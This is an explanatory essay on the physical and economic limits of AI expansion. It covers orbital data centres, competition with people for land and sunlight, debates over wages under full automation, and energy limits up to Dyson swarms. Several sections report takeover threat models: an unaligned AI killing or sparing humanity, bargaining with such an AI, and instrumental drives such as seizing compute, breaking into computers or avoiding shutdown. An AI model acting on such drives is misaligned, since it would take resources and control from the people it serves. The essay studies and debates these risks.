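Nearly all of a computer's electricity ends up as heat, so a one-gigawatt data centre in orbit would need about 1.2 km² of radiators, before counting heat absorbed from outside. A panel with one side facing Earth from 650 km up would absorb roughly 180 W/m², raising the area needed to about 1.5 km². If the other side faced the Sun and absorbed a fifth of its light, that would add about 270 W/m² and raise the area to 2.6 km². Designers would avoid this by turning the panels edge-on to the Sun. They could also run the panels hotter, since radiated heat rises with the fourth power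 of temperature. At 350 kelvin, 0.65 km² would be enough without outside heat.

The solar panels would have to be larger than the radiators anyway. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,360 W/m², so panels that convert a quarter of it would need 2.9 km² to supply one gigawatt. Cooling is therefore physically possible, and weight is the harder problem. Elon Musk has suggested 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, or 10 kg per kilowatt. Each kilowatt needs about 1.2 m² of radiator and 2.9 m² of solar panel, so even if the chips weighed nothing, the radiators and panels would have to average less than 2.5 kg per square metre.

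At Musk's figure, one gigawatt of satellites would weigh 10,000 tonnes. Google thinks launch prices could fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, at which point launching them would cost $2 billion. Five years of electricity on the ground would cost $4.4 billion at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so orbit could be cheaper. At $1,500 per kilogram, which is closer to recent list prices, the launch would cost $15 billion and orbit would be much more expensive.

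A stronger argument against orbital data centres than cooling is that electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. A data centre in orbit needs the same expensive, scarce processors and memory as one on the ground. It also exposes them to radiation, and no technician is on site to replace failed parts. Supporters can answer that the main saving is time, because expensive chips earn nothing while a data centre on the ground waits years for a grid connection. But this helps only if launching thousands of tonnes of equipment is quicker than getting a connection or turbines.

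SpaceX plans to build a $24 billion data centre on the ground at Starbase rather than wait for orbital ones. The project appears to have received the first permit Texas issued after resuming reviews, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Residents are already objecting to the water it would use.

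## Sunlight and land for people or for machines

Residents near Starbase can object to a data centre's water use because they rely on the same supply. On a larger scale, people and machines could compete for sunlight and land, since crops and solar panels both need them. If an AI could do more work with a hectare than a person could, the AI's owner could afford to pay a higher rent for that land than the person could.

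### One hectare of crops or panels

The LessWrong estimate that put AI ahead of people by nearly two to one starts from sunlight. Crops turn about 0.35% of it into food. Solar panels turn about 13% into electricity, after losses in distribution. The author assumes that an AI needs 2 kilowatts to do the work of a person who runs on 100 watts, so it gets only 5% as much work from each joule. Multiplying the last two figures gives

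13% × 5% = 0.65%

for the AI, against 0.35% for the person.

The weakest number is the 2 kilowatts. That is the power of ten consumer graphics cards, and the author offers no evidence that ten cards can do a person's job. At 4 kilowatts, the AI and the person would be about equally efficient. The estimate also assumes that people work day and night. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year needs food for all 8,760, while a busy data centre works nearly all the time. Correcting for this shifts the comparison in the AI's favour by a factor of about four.

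In a fairly sunny place, a hectare receives about 2 megawatts of sunlight, averaged over the whole year, including nights. At 0.25 to 0.35% efficiency, crops turn this into 5 to 7 kilowatts of food, enough for 50 to 70 people. That is realistic for a very productive crop that people eat directly, since a typical American maize harvest of 11 tonnes per hectare contains about 5 kilowatts of food energy when averaged over the year. The world feeds only about five people per hectare of cropland, because many fields yield far less than American maize fields and much of the harvest is fed to animals, made into fuel or wasted.

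Panels covering the whole hectare would supply 260 kilowatts at 13% efficiency. Rows of panels need gaps between them, so a tightly packed solar farm might supply roughly 200, and many existing ones supply closer to 100 kilowatts.

| Use of the hectare | Average power | Workers, or their equivalent, active at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| Crops for 50 to 70 people | 5–7 kW of food | 11–16 |
| Panels, 16 kW per AI worker | 200 kW of electricity | 12 |
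| Panels, 2 kW per AI worker | 200 kW of electricity | 100 |
| Panels, coding agents | 200 kW of electricity | About 2,700 |

The second row uses the server with eight B200 chips from the earlier discussion of superintelligence, assuming it does one person's work. The last row uses Bahi's 150 watt-hours for a coding task that would take a programmer two hours. For that kind of task, an area of panels supports nearly 200 times as much work as the same area of crops, not counting failed attempts and the time people spend checking the results. Panels and crops break even at about 15 kilowatts per AI worker, so the comparison depends mostly on how much power an AI needs for the job.

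Feeding people also takes energy beyond sunlight. The American food system uses about 500 gigawatts, or 1,500 watts per person, while American brains use 6.6 gigawatts. At that rate, growing, processing, chilling and cooking food for 60 people would take another 90 kilowatts. Solar panels supplying that power would need nearly half a hectare more, so each hectare would support about 41 people instead of 60. The estimate for AI needs a similar correction for making chips, panels and batteries, but few companies publish the figures.

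So far, machines hardly compete with people for land. The world's data centres drew an average of 55 gigawatts in 2025, which solar panels could supply by covering 275,000 hectares, an area less than 0.02% the size of the world's cropland. Panels also work in deserts, where crops don't grow. Covering all the cropland with panels would yield about 320 terawatts, more than 80 times the world's present electricity supply. Machines would have to use vastly more power than they do now before they took much land from farmers, though their demand for power could raise the price of farmland long before panels covered it.

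### Horses and tractors

Tractors, lorries and cars replaced most of the horses and mules in the United States during the twentieth century. In the late 1910s, the country had about 26 million of these animals, and their feed took up roughly 36 million hectares, around a quarter of the harvested cropland. By 1960, about 3 million were left, and farmers had put nearly all of that land to other uses.

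Each draft animal needed about 1.4 hectares of land. If it pulled at one horsepower (746 watts) for 1,000 hours a year, it did about 750 kilowatt-hours of work. Solar panels on the same land would supply about 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a year, over 3,000 times as much. The tractors that replaced horses ran on petroleum, which takes almost no farmland, so mechanisation freed land to grow food for people, whereas AI that ran on sunlight would need land for its panels.

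Feed was only part of what made horses expensive. The economist Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, thinks feed mattered less than urban land for stables and the human time spent looking after the animals, and points out that calories were getting cheaper. This seems a better account of cities than of farms, where feed took up a quarter of the crops. Whichever cost mattered more, horses were replaced even though they still had a comparative advantage in pulling things.

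The analogy with horses replaced by tractors fails in one important respect, because people can own land, buy shares in the companies that make the machines and vote to limit their use. So those who own land or machines could get richer as their own labour lost value.

But these protections have failed people before. Smith notes that growing cash crops probably worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s, because markets sent local resources to richer buyers far away. India's colonial government didn't answer to the people who starved. The famine is therefore a reason to value the vote and to doubt that property rights alone will keep people fed.

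### Comparative advantage

Smith accepts that AI may one day be better than people at every task. He argues that people could still have plentiful, well-paid work because of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in whatever it can make while giving up the least of the other things it could have made, and even someone who is worse than everyone else at everything has one.

In Smith's example, an AI working as a doctor for an hour produces $1,000 of value, and a human doctor produces $200. But the computing used in that hour could produce $2,000 if the AI worked as an electrical engineer instead. It therefore makes more sense to leave medicine to the human, even though the AI is five times as good at it.

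The argument works only if something limits AI but not people. Smith proposes computing power, because people can think and lift things without it. He thinks the argument holds even if computing gets cheaper, because he expects a richer society to find more valuable uses for AI, so diverting it to less valuable ones would still mean giving up a lot.

He is less confident about energy, since people need it too. If owners of AI could make unlimited computing power just by using more energy, they might bid up the price of energy until others couldn't afford fuel or food. He doubts this will happen, partly because chip factories are so expensive. The cost of a new one doubles every four years, according to a rule of thumb called Rock's Law, so something other than energy must be limiting the supply of chips. In a 2026 repost of the essay, he recommends legal limits on the land and energy that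 data centres can take, so that enough remains for people.

### A wage that doesn't buy food

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, replies that comparative advantage says nothing about how high wages will be. Suppose an AI and a person can each spend a day writing either computer programs or letters:

| | Programs in a day | Letters in a day |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 200 |
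| Person | 1 | 20 |

The AI gives up half a program for every letter it writes, while the person gives up a twentieth of a program. Both gain if the person writes letters and trades them for programs at any rate between those two. At best, the person can trade a day's 20 letters for 10 programs, ten times as many as they could have written alone.

But nobody will pay more for those letters than it would cost to have the AI write them, which is a tenth of the AI's daily rent. If the AI rents for $20 a day, the person can earn at most $2 a day. If food costs $5 a day, the person has gained from trade and still can't afford to eat. If computing were so scarce that the AI rented for $2,000 a day, the same person could earn up to $200, as Smith hopes. The table is the same in both cases, so we can't use comparative advantage to predict which will happen.

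Restrepo (2025) reaches the same ceiling in *We Won't be Missed*, which models the whole economy. As computing power grows, wages converge to the value of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. That value needn't be small. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's finding that average wages end up higher than before if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. The finding therefore doesn't cover an economy where land or energy is also scarce.

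Barnett's argument turns on exactly those resources. He uses a standard equation for a country's output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1

Y is output, A is the level of technology and K is capital such as factories and roads. L is labour, which includes AIs once they can do any job. W is land, or anything else that nobody can make more of. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which here is aY/L. If labour and capital both grow x-fold while land and technology stay fixed, wages are multiplied by x^(−c). If c is 0.1 and labour and capital grow a thousandfold, wages fall by about half.

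Better technology could easily make up for that, and Barnett thinks wages may well rise for many years after AI can do every job. But he doubts that technology can keep improving forever, because even 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, more AIs mean lower wages. In the past, wages couldn't stay too low to feed workers, because workers starved and labour became scarce again. With AIs doing the work, wages could fall as low as the cost of running an AI. He guesses there is a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100.

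Barnett's equation has a harsher implication for food. Rent per hectare is cY/W, so a wage divided by the rent is

(a / c) × (W / L)

If the labour force grows a thousandfold, a day's pay rents a thousandth as much land, however productive the economy becomes. Good farmland in Iowa rents for roughly $700 a hectare per year, so the sixtieth of a hectare that could feed one person costs about $12 a year. A thousandfold rise relative to wages would be like paying $12,000 a year today, which many Americans could afford but most people in the world couldn't. At the present average of a fifth of a hectare per person, it would be like paying $140,000. Technology could still help by letting people produce food on less land.

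A sixtieth of a hectare of solar panels supplies about 29,000 kilowatt-hours a year, enough to run an AI at nearly 15 kilowatts for the 2,000 hours a person would work in that time. If the AI can do the person's work on less power than that, and chips and panels have become cheap, its owner can pay more for the land than a person fed by it can earn. Chips are far from cheap today, because they cost much more than the electricity they use.

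Smith and Barnett therefore disagree mainly about which resource will be scarce. In 2026, AI companies are short of memory, turbines and grid connections, while land and sunlight are plentiful, which fits Smith's view. That could change if AIs learned to build chip factories and power plants quickly, since this would remove the shortages that keep AI expensive.

Other objections to Smith's reasoning don't depend on land. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* argues that the theory's simplifying assumptions fail in conditions so different from those it describes. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that people could keep an advantage in a few remaining tasks but earn a fraction of their present pay. Smith allows for some of this. He says only that good jobs are possible, and he worries about inequality and about workers having to retrain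 repeatedly.

Low wages also needn't mean poverty. Barnett expects people to have other income, from investments, the state or charity. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict in *Life after work* that full automation will probably make most people much better off even as wages collapse. On Barnett's equation, the owners of land and capital would receive most of the new wealth, so this is plausible for people who own some land or capital, or whose governments tax those who do. Smith assumes throughout that people own the AI, and worries that AI may come to own itself.

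### Earth's share of the Sun

If AIs came to hold all the power, people's property and votes might no longer protect them. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, argues that the size of the Solar System wouldn't protect them either. He disagrees with some optimists who think it is so large that a superintelligence wouldn't bother with Earth.

Seen from the Sun, Earth covers a tiny part of the sky. Dividing the area of its disc by the area of a sphere with the radius of its orbit gives

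πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose less than a billionth of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't mean he would agree. A superintelligence that wanted as much energy as possible and cared nothing for people wouldn't leave the gap, because it would get slightly more energy without it.

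He doesn't think trade would help. To sell Arnault something for $77, you need to offer something he can't get for less elsewhere. A superintelligence could probably use Earth's sunlight to produce more of what it values than people could produce for it with the same sunlight. He says comparative advantage assumes that both parties go on existing, and that horses were sent to glue factories because this was sometimes worth more than paying for their hay.

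Commenters on the post pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, so anyone who predicted that he would spare something for others would have been right. One thought he would gladly spend $77 to save a harmless alien species. Another answered that humanity has no special claim on an AI's charity, because every earlier AI model might want its own Earth too. The charity objection doesn't refute Yudkowsky's point, since he grants that Arnault would pay for something he wanted. A large fortune makes a gift easier to afford, but Arnault would still have to want to give it.

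Keeping humans alive could take very little sunlight. Yudkowsky himself calculates that eight billion human bodies run on 800 gigawatts. Growing enough food to supply that energy with ordinary crops takes about 270 terawatts of sunlight, or 0.15% of what reaches Earth. As a share of the Sun's total output, that is equivalent to 12 cents out of Arnault's fortune.

### Whether a little concern would be enough

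Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had already made the main reply in 2023, in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares. Christiano estimates that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, so he argues that even a very slight preference for keeping people alive would outweigh the gain. Humanity, he says, would happily spend more than a trillionth of its income, about $100 a year, on many things it barely cares about, such as treating fictional characters well. He sees no reason to be confident that AIs would lack every preference of this kind.

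He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and thinks conflict is the most likely cause. An AI racing a rival for control could lose everything by delaying a few days, whereas a delay that short would barely affect a united AI civilisation.

Soares answers that he was writing only about an AI that doesn't care about people at all. He thinks an AI is moderately likely to care slightly about something resembling humans, but suspects that it would then build an improved version and let the original humans die. In his view, getting an AI to care even a little in the right way is almost as hard as getting it to fully share human values. This is the main disagreement between the two, since both accept that an indifferent AI would be deadly and that a slightly caring one might not be.

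Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and would use well under a billionth of the resources the AI would eventually control. Keeping only digital copies of people might use a trillionth. It gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to spare people.

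A small motive to spare people could still fail. An impatient AI might consider a month's delay a serious loss, competing AIs might be unable to agree to slow down, or the AI might neglect such a minor priority, as human organisations often do. After allowing for these possibilities and for deaths in the takeover itself, Redwood Research expects about half of humanity to die if AIs seize power, with a 25% chance of extinction.

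The author calls these notes low-effort, and the result depends heavily on the 85% figure. One reader who accepted the rest of the reasoning couldn't put that chance above 10 to 15%, which would make extinction far more likely. Nobody has evidence about such an AI's preferences that could decide between the two figures. The amount of resources an AI would give up by sparing people follows from fairly simple physics, and both sides agree that it is tiny.

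### Bargaining

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them if it expected something in return. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) defends an old proposal that relies on simulations. If people in some other possible world build safe AI and become very powerful, they could simulate AIs that believe they have just taken over the Earth, and reward those that treat their humans well. An AI that had really taken over couldn't rule out being in such a simulation.

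The proposal benefits from the low price of mercy. If sparing people costs a billionth of a star's output, and the reward is a thousandth of one, the AI should accept whenever it sees more than a one-in-a-million chance that the offer is real:

10⁻⁹ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

However, this assumes that the AI would reason about such offers in this way, and that people who had survived would choose to spend their resources on it. Soares argues that decision theory does not guarantee this. One commenter on his earlier post described it as a desperate last attempt, because it hardly depends on anything people do now.

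People could make a simpler bargain while they still have power. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes offering deals to an AI that is strong enough to attempt a takeover but unsure of winning. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues there that an agent with no cooperative options has only uncooperative ones. A deal could guarantee the AI a modest share of resources instead of leaving it to gamble on getting all of them. People would have much more to offer at that stage than after losing control of the land and power stations, but the AI would need a reason to believe that they would keep their word.

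## How far an expanding AI could go before physics stopped it

A guaranteed share of resources would satisfy an AI only if it didn't want much more. Several researchers expect most advanced AIs to want as much as they can get, almost regardless of their goals. An AI like that would expand until it reached a limit, and the known physical limits are far beyond today's world economy.

### Why most goals call for resources

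The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently. He calls these tendencies drives and expects them to appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), posted on his Self-Aware Systems website, he gives the example of a robot that only wants to play good chess. It would have a reason to acquire computing power to choose its moves and money to buy chess books and tutors, even by breaking into computers or robbing banks. It would also want these resources soon, so that it could use them for longer and keep others from getting them first.

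Bostrom (2012) argues more generally, in *The Superintelligent Will*, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same things because those things would help them achieve almost any goal in a wide range of situations. He calls this instrumental convergence. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns without any urge to do so, because failing to file would get in the way of other things they want. On this account, an AI could take over a power station because doing so served some other goal, without being greedy.

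One might hope that an efficient AI wouldn't need to expand. But what an agent achieves is roughly

output = efficiency × resources

so an AI that gets twice as much out of each joule also gains twice as much by acquiring another joule. If its goal has no upper limit, greater efficiency gives it more reason to expand.

A goal with an upper limit removes most of an AI's motive to expand, but only once the AI has nearly achieved it. Suppose an AI has to prove one theorem and is 99.9% sure that its proof is correct. More computing power could raise its chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points. If seizing a data centre carried a 1% risk of someone shutting the AI down before it delivered the proof, the AI would do better not to seize it. But an AI that hadn't yet found a proof might still seek a great deal of computing power. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky speculated that an AI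 trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, might use up the Earth to build supercomputers.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes a more basic objection, that an algorithm's goals mean nothing outside the search space its designers defined. A chess program with more computing power examines more chess moves, but its search space still doesn't include actions like robbing a bank. The objection is right about chess programs but less reassuring about agents that write and run their own code on internet-connected computers, because their search space includes most of what a person could do at a keyboard.

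An AI might also use its resources at once instead of investing them if it cared much more about the present than the future. If investing could double its resources every year, it would have to value a result next year at less than half of the same result today for this to make sense. Expansion can also be risky, since other agents may resist and the AI could lose what it already has. Laws or owners could limit expansion, and LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* notes that an AI could have the goal of using as few resources as possible.

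Bostrom claims only that the pattern holds for a wide range of goals, so these exceptions don't refute him. They do weaken the step from "most possible goals" to "the AIs people will build", because developers don't pick goals at random. But even a few expansive AIs might end up with most of the resources. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, point out that a civilisation with limited wants could stay at home, but that this is risky if others are expanding. If a thousand AIs stop growing and another of the same size keeps doubling, it will have more than all the others combined after about ten doublings.

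### Factories that build factories

An AI on Earth could expand only as fast as machines can build more machines. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimates how fast that would be if AI could do all the work people do, including physical work through robots.

Companies today have little reason to double the number of factories, because nobody would be available to staff them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Robots would change this, because factories could make the robots needed to staff new factories. Binder supposes that a robot costs $30,000 and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour. It would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of working around the clock.

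To estimate the growth rate, Binder uses official tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017, along with the machines and buildings each industry had. He applies the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it puts everything it makes into making more. He estimates that output could double about once a year.

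A simple model shows how this depends on reinvestment. Suppose machines can build their own equivalent in a year, after repairs, and that a share s of this goes into new machines while people consume the rest. The doubling time in years is then

ln 2 / ln(1 + s)

If an economy reinvests all its output (s = 1), output doubles in a year. If it reinvests half, doubling takes 1.7 years, which matches Binder's figure of 20 months. If it reinvests 3%, doubling takes 23 years, which is closer to the pace people are used to.

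Binder finds that the result still holds when he accounts for several complications. With construction delays, the doubling time is still well under two years, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants brings it closer to two. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so more expensive ores would hardly matter. He expects only oil to run short. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other tasks could move to that one, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

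The first doubling would be slower, because today's economy is built to supply consumers. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions a year.

That figure for robots looks optimistic. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot output now doubles about every three years and can't grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, accurate movement at a joint, limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. This is 30 times current output, so doubling output every year would reach the limit in five years. Even ten million humanoids a year would be 20 times the limit. Epoch AI expects manufacturers to build more gearbox factories. But a table of 402 industries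 is too coarse to show a shortage of one component, and it wouldn't have shown the 2026 memory shortage in advance either.

A one-year doubling time would be extraordinary, but economic growth has sped up by larger factors before. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, divides human history into three periods of growth, with doubling times of a quarter of a million years, then a thousand years and now fifteen. The first change sped growth up 250-fold and the second about 67-fold, while going from fifteen years to one would be only a 15-fold increase. Two earlier changes are too few to support a forecast, but they make it hard to dismiss Binder's figure as absurd.

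Binder's estimate is best read as conditional, because he concedes that current systems aren't close to doing all human work and expects regulation to slow the growth. He doubts that regulation would stop it, since a country or state that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours.

### The heat limit on Earth

Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat. A car's motion becomes heat in its brakes and tyres, and a chip turns nearly all its electricity into heat. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculate what happens to an Earth-like planet if this heat keeps growing exponentially.

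The world used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of 2 × 10¹³ watts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the atmosphere trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, so waste heat is a negligible part of global warming today.

The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts in total. Six doublings of energy use would multiply it by 64:

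64 × 2 × 10¹³ W ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁵ W

This is about 1% of the absorbed sunlight. The planet has to radiate 1% more heat to balance it, and radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the temperature has to rise by about a quarter of 1%. For the average surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C), that is a rise of 0.7 kelvin. Using 255 kelvin, the temperature at which the Earth as a whole radiates to space, gives 0.6 kelvin.

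For larger amounts of heat, the formula of Balbi and Lingam can be written as

ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q / 238)^(1/4) − 1]

where ΔT is the warming in kelvin and Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre. They consider several levels of warming that could make the planet less habitable. A rapid rise of 6 kelvin might cause ecosystems to collapse worldwide, according to one set of models. A rise of about 12 could make large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals. At about 42, so much water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere that the planet could lose its oceans to space.

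| Direct warming | Waste heat | Doublings from today | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years | Growing 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 K | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ W | 6 | 6 years | 12 years | 210 years |
| 6 K | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ W | 9 | 9 years | 18 years | 310 years |
| 12 K | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ W | 10 | 10 years | 20 years | 350 years |
| 42 K | 8.8 × 10¹⁶ W | 12 | 12 years | 24 years | 420 years |

The last column shows that humans face this problem too. Two per cent is about the average growth rate since 1800, and Balbi and Lingam conclude that growth of even 1% a year would make a planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. Binder's growth rates would do the same within a few decades if energy use grew in step with output.

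The warming figures are probably too low, because the formula holds the atmosphere fixed, while real warming adds water vapour, which traps more heat. When Balbi and Lingam tested the formula against climate simulations of heat from industrial regions, it gave 0.36 kelvin and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54. Correcting this would hardly change the number of possible doublings, because each doubling adds as much heat as all the previous ones combined. Even cutting waste heat to a tenth would allow only 3.3 more doublings.

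Efficiency can't raise this limit on energy use, because a more efficient chip does more computing with each joule but still turns that joule into heat. An AI confined to Earth could therefore keep increasing its output after its energy use stopped growing, as long as it kept improving its efficiency.

Solar power on the ground is a partial exception. Coal and uranium release stored energy, whereas most of the sunlight that hits a panel would have warmed the ground anyway. The extra heat comes from light that the ground would have reflected but the darker panel absorbs. For perfectly efficient panels that reflect nothing, the extra heat is 30% of the power they supply, because the Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight.

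Real solar panels add heat when they absorb more light than the ground they cover. Suppose a panel reflects 10% of the light and turns 20% into electricity. On bright desert, otherwise the obvious place for panels, the ground reflects 30%. The panel therefore absorbs an extra 20% of the light, and each joule of electricity adds a joule of heat, the same as from a nuclear plant with no losses. On darker ground that reflects 15%, each joule of electricity adds only a quarter of a joule of heat. Even perfect panels covering the whole planet, oceans included, would supply only 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, about 13 doublings from present use.

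Balbi and Lingam see three main paths for a species that reaches the heat limit. It can keep growing and make its planet uninhabitable, hold its energy use steady, or move its energy use into space. It might also shade the planet with reflective particles or structures in orbit, which would offset the heat for a while.

The thresholds in the table apply to living things. Robots don't need liquid water, and the Landauer limit is only 15% higher at 330 kelvin than at 288. An AI that didn't care whether people or ecosystems survived could let the Earth get much hotter before the heat interfered with its own machines, so the heat limit would stop its expansion too late to protect anyone.

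### Taking Mercury apart

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, 19 trillion times as much as people use. Human energy use would have to double about 44 times to match it. To collect most of that power, an AI would need a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) proposes building one out of the planet Mercury.

A sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun has an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres. If half of Mercury's mass became collectors, there would be 3.9 kg for each square metre, as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface and assume that:

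- the collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as usable power;
- a tenth of that power goes into launching material, and the rest into processing it or into losses;
- turning the launched material into working collectors takes five years;
- half of the material is suitable.

The new collectors send power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. On these assumptions, the whole planet would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

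A rough calculation shows why the expansion could be so fast. One square kilometre of solar collectors near Mercury catches about 9 gigawatts of sunlight and delivers 3 gigawatts of power. If a tenth of that power goes to launching material, at 9 megajoules per kilogram, it lifts about 33 kg a second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years. Half of this material makes about 670 square kilometres of new collectors. If the area grew 670-fold every five years, the collectors would cover the full sphere around the Sun during the sixth cycle, after about 30 years.

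This amounts to doubling every six or seven months, faster than Binder's estimate for an American economy in which robots do everything. Energy sets the limit in the calculation, which assumes that the mines, launchers and factories can multiply just as fast. If the collector area doubled once a year, the swarm would take 55 years. Robot production now doubles every three years, and at that rate the swarm would take about 165. Both periods are short by astronomical standards, so the exact rate matters more to people living at the time than to whether the project could finish.

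Energy isn't the main obstacle to dismantling Mercury. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If a tenth of the energy used goes toward overcoming gravity, the job needs 1.8 × 10³¹ joules, which a finished swarm could deliver in less than two days.

Heat is a bigger problem. The blogger thequantummilkman criticises this part of the plan in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, and Armstrong and Sandberg themselves mention worries about cooling the core. If nine-tenths of the energy turned into heat on Mercury over the last four years, the heat would amount to about 1.3 × 10²³ watts, or 1.7 billion watts per square metre of the planet's surface. To radiate that away, the surface would have to reach about 13,000 kelvin, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface, which no mine would survive.

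Processing the material in orbit would avoid most of the heat. Launchers that were 90% efficient would then produce about 0.6 megajoules of heat per kilogram launched, enough to warm rock by roughly 600 degrees, and the departing rock could carry that heat away. At 50% efficiency, the heat would be nine times as great, enough to melt rock. So keeping to the timetable seems to require launchers far better than anything that exists at this scale. Otherwise, the schedule would have to be much slower.

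Another way to reduce the heat is to move less material. Armstrong and Sandberg think the collectors would probably be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a light frame. The film alone would take about a thousandth of Mercury's mass, so dismantling the whole planet may be unnecessary.

Sending the power back to Mercury is also untested. Mirrors can't make a surface hotter than the Sun's surface, so they could deliver at most about 5 × 10²¹ watts to Mercury, roughly a thirtieth of what the last four years require. The collectors would therefore have to turn sunlight into electricity and then into microwave or laser beams. Nobody has built a self-reproducing mine, even on Earth, where engineers could repair it. None of this conflicts with known physics, and Armstrong and Sandberg present the plan as a study of what physics would allow, without claiming that anyone knows how to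 do it.

### Growth at less than the speed of light

Once an AI was using all of the Sun's energy output, it would need another star to double its energy use again. The nearest is over four light years away, so growth would slow down no matter how good the technology was.

If an AI expands in every direction at a steady speed, the volume it has reached grows with the cube of the time since it set out. Doubling that volume takes about 26% of the time already elapsed, because 1.26³ ≈ 2. After 1,000 years of expansion, the next doubling takes about 260 years, and after a million years it takes about 260,000. An economy that had doubled every year inside the Solar System would grow much more slowly once its growth depended on reaching new space.

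Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a Dyson swarm could collect enough energy in six hours to launch two fusion-powered probes, at 80% of the speed of light, towards each of about 760 million galaxies. Each probe would carry a machine that could copy itself on arrival. The six-hour figure assumes the machine weighs 30 grams, an estimate based partly on how acorns and bacteria reproduce. If it weighed 500 tonnes, collecting the energy would take 11,400 years.

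The expansion of the universe sets the final limit. Distant galaxies are receding at an increasing rate, so a probe that leaves today can never reach most of them. Probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about four billion galaxies, compared with only about 116 million at 50%.

Astronomers have seen no sign of a civilisation expanding across space. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a civilisation that started expanding a few billion years ago could have reached us by now from any of millions of galaxies. The lack of any sign is some evidence that expansion is harder than it seems in theory, or that those who could expand choose not to. It could equally be because intelligent life is very rare, in which case it isn't evidence about how far an AI from Earth could go.

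### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues suggest another reason for the empty sky. Advanced civilisations may already have spread widely and then shut down to wait until the universe is colder. Sandberg's team calls this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

The idea comes from the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which is lower for a colder machine. Refrigeration would use up the energy saved, so the machine needs naturally cold surroundings. Almost everywhere, the coldest available is the background radiation left over from the early universe, which is now at about 3 kelvin and cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, at which one joule could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. The energy in the Earth's mass could then power more computing than that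 of the whole observable universe could today.

The full gain is probably out of reach, because a machine running near the floor would have to wait about 100 quadrillion years after each erasure for the heat to leak away. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10⁻⁸ kelvin more realistic, which the universe will reach in about 270 billion years. Each joule would then still allow about 300 million times as much computation as it does now. They describe a civilisation that lives on the matter of a whole supercluster of galaxies but uses only 10¹⁰ watts, about the output of a very large power plant.

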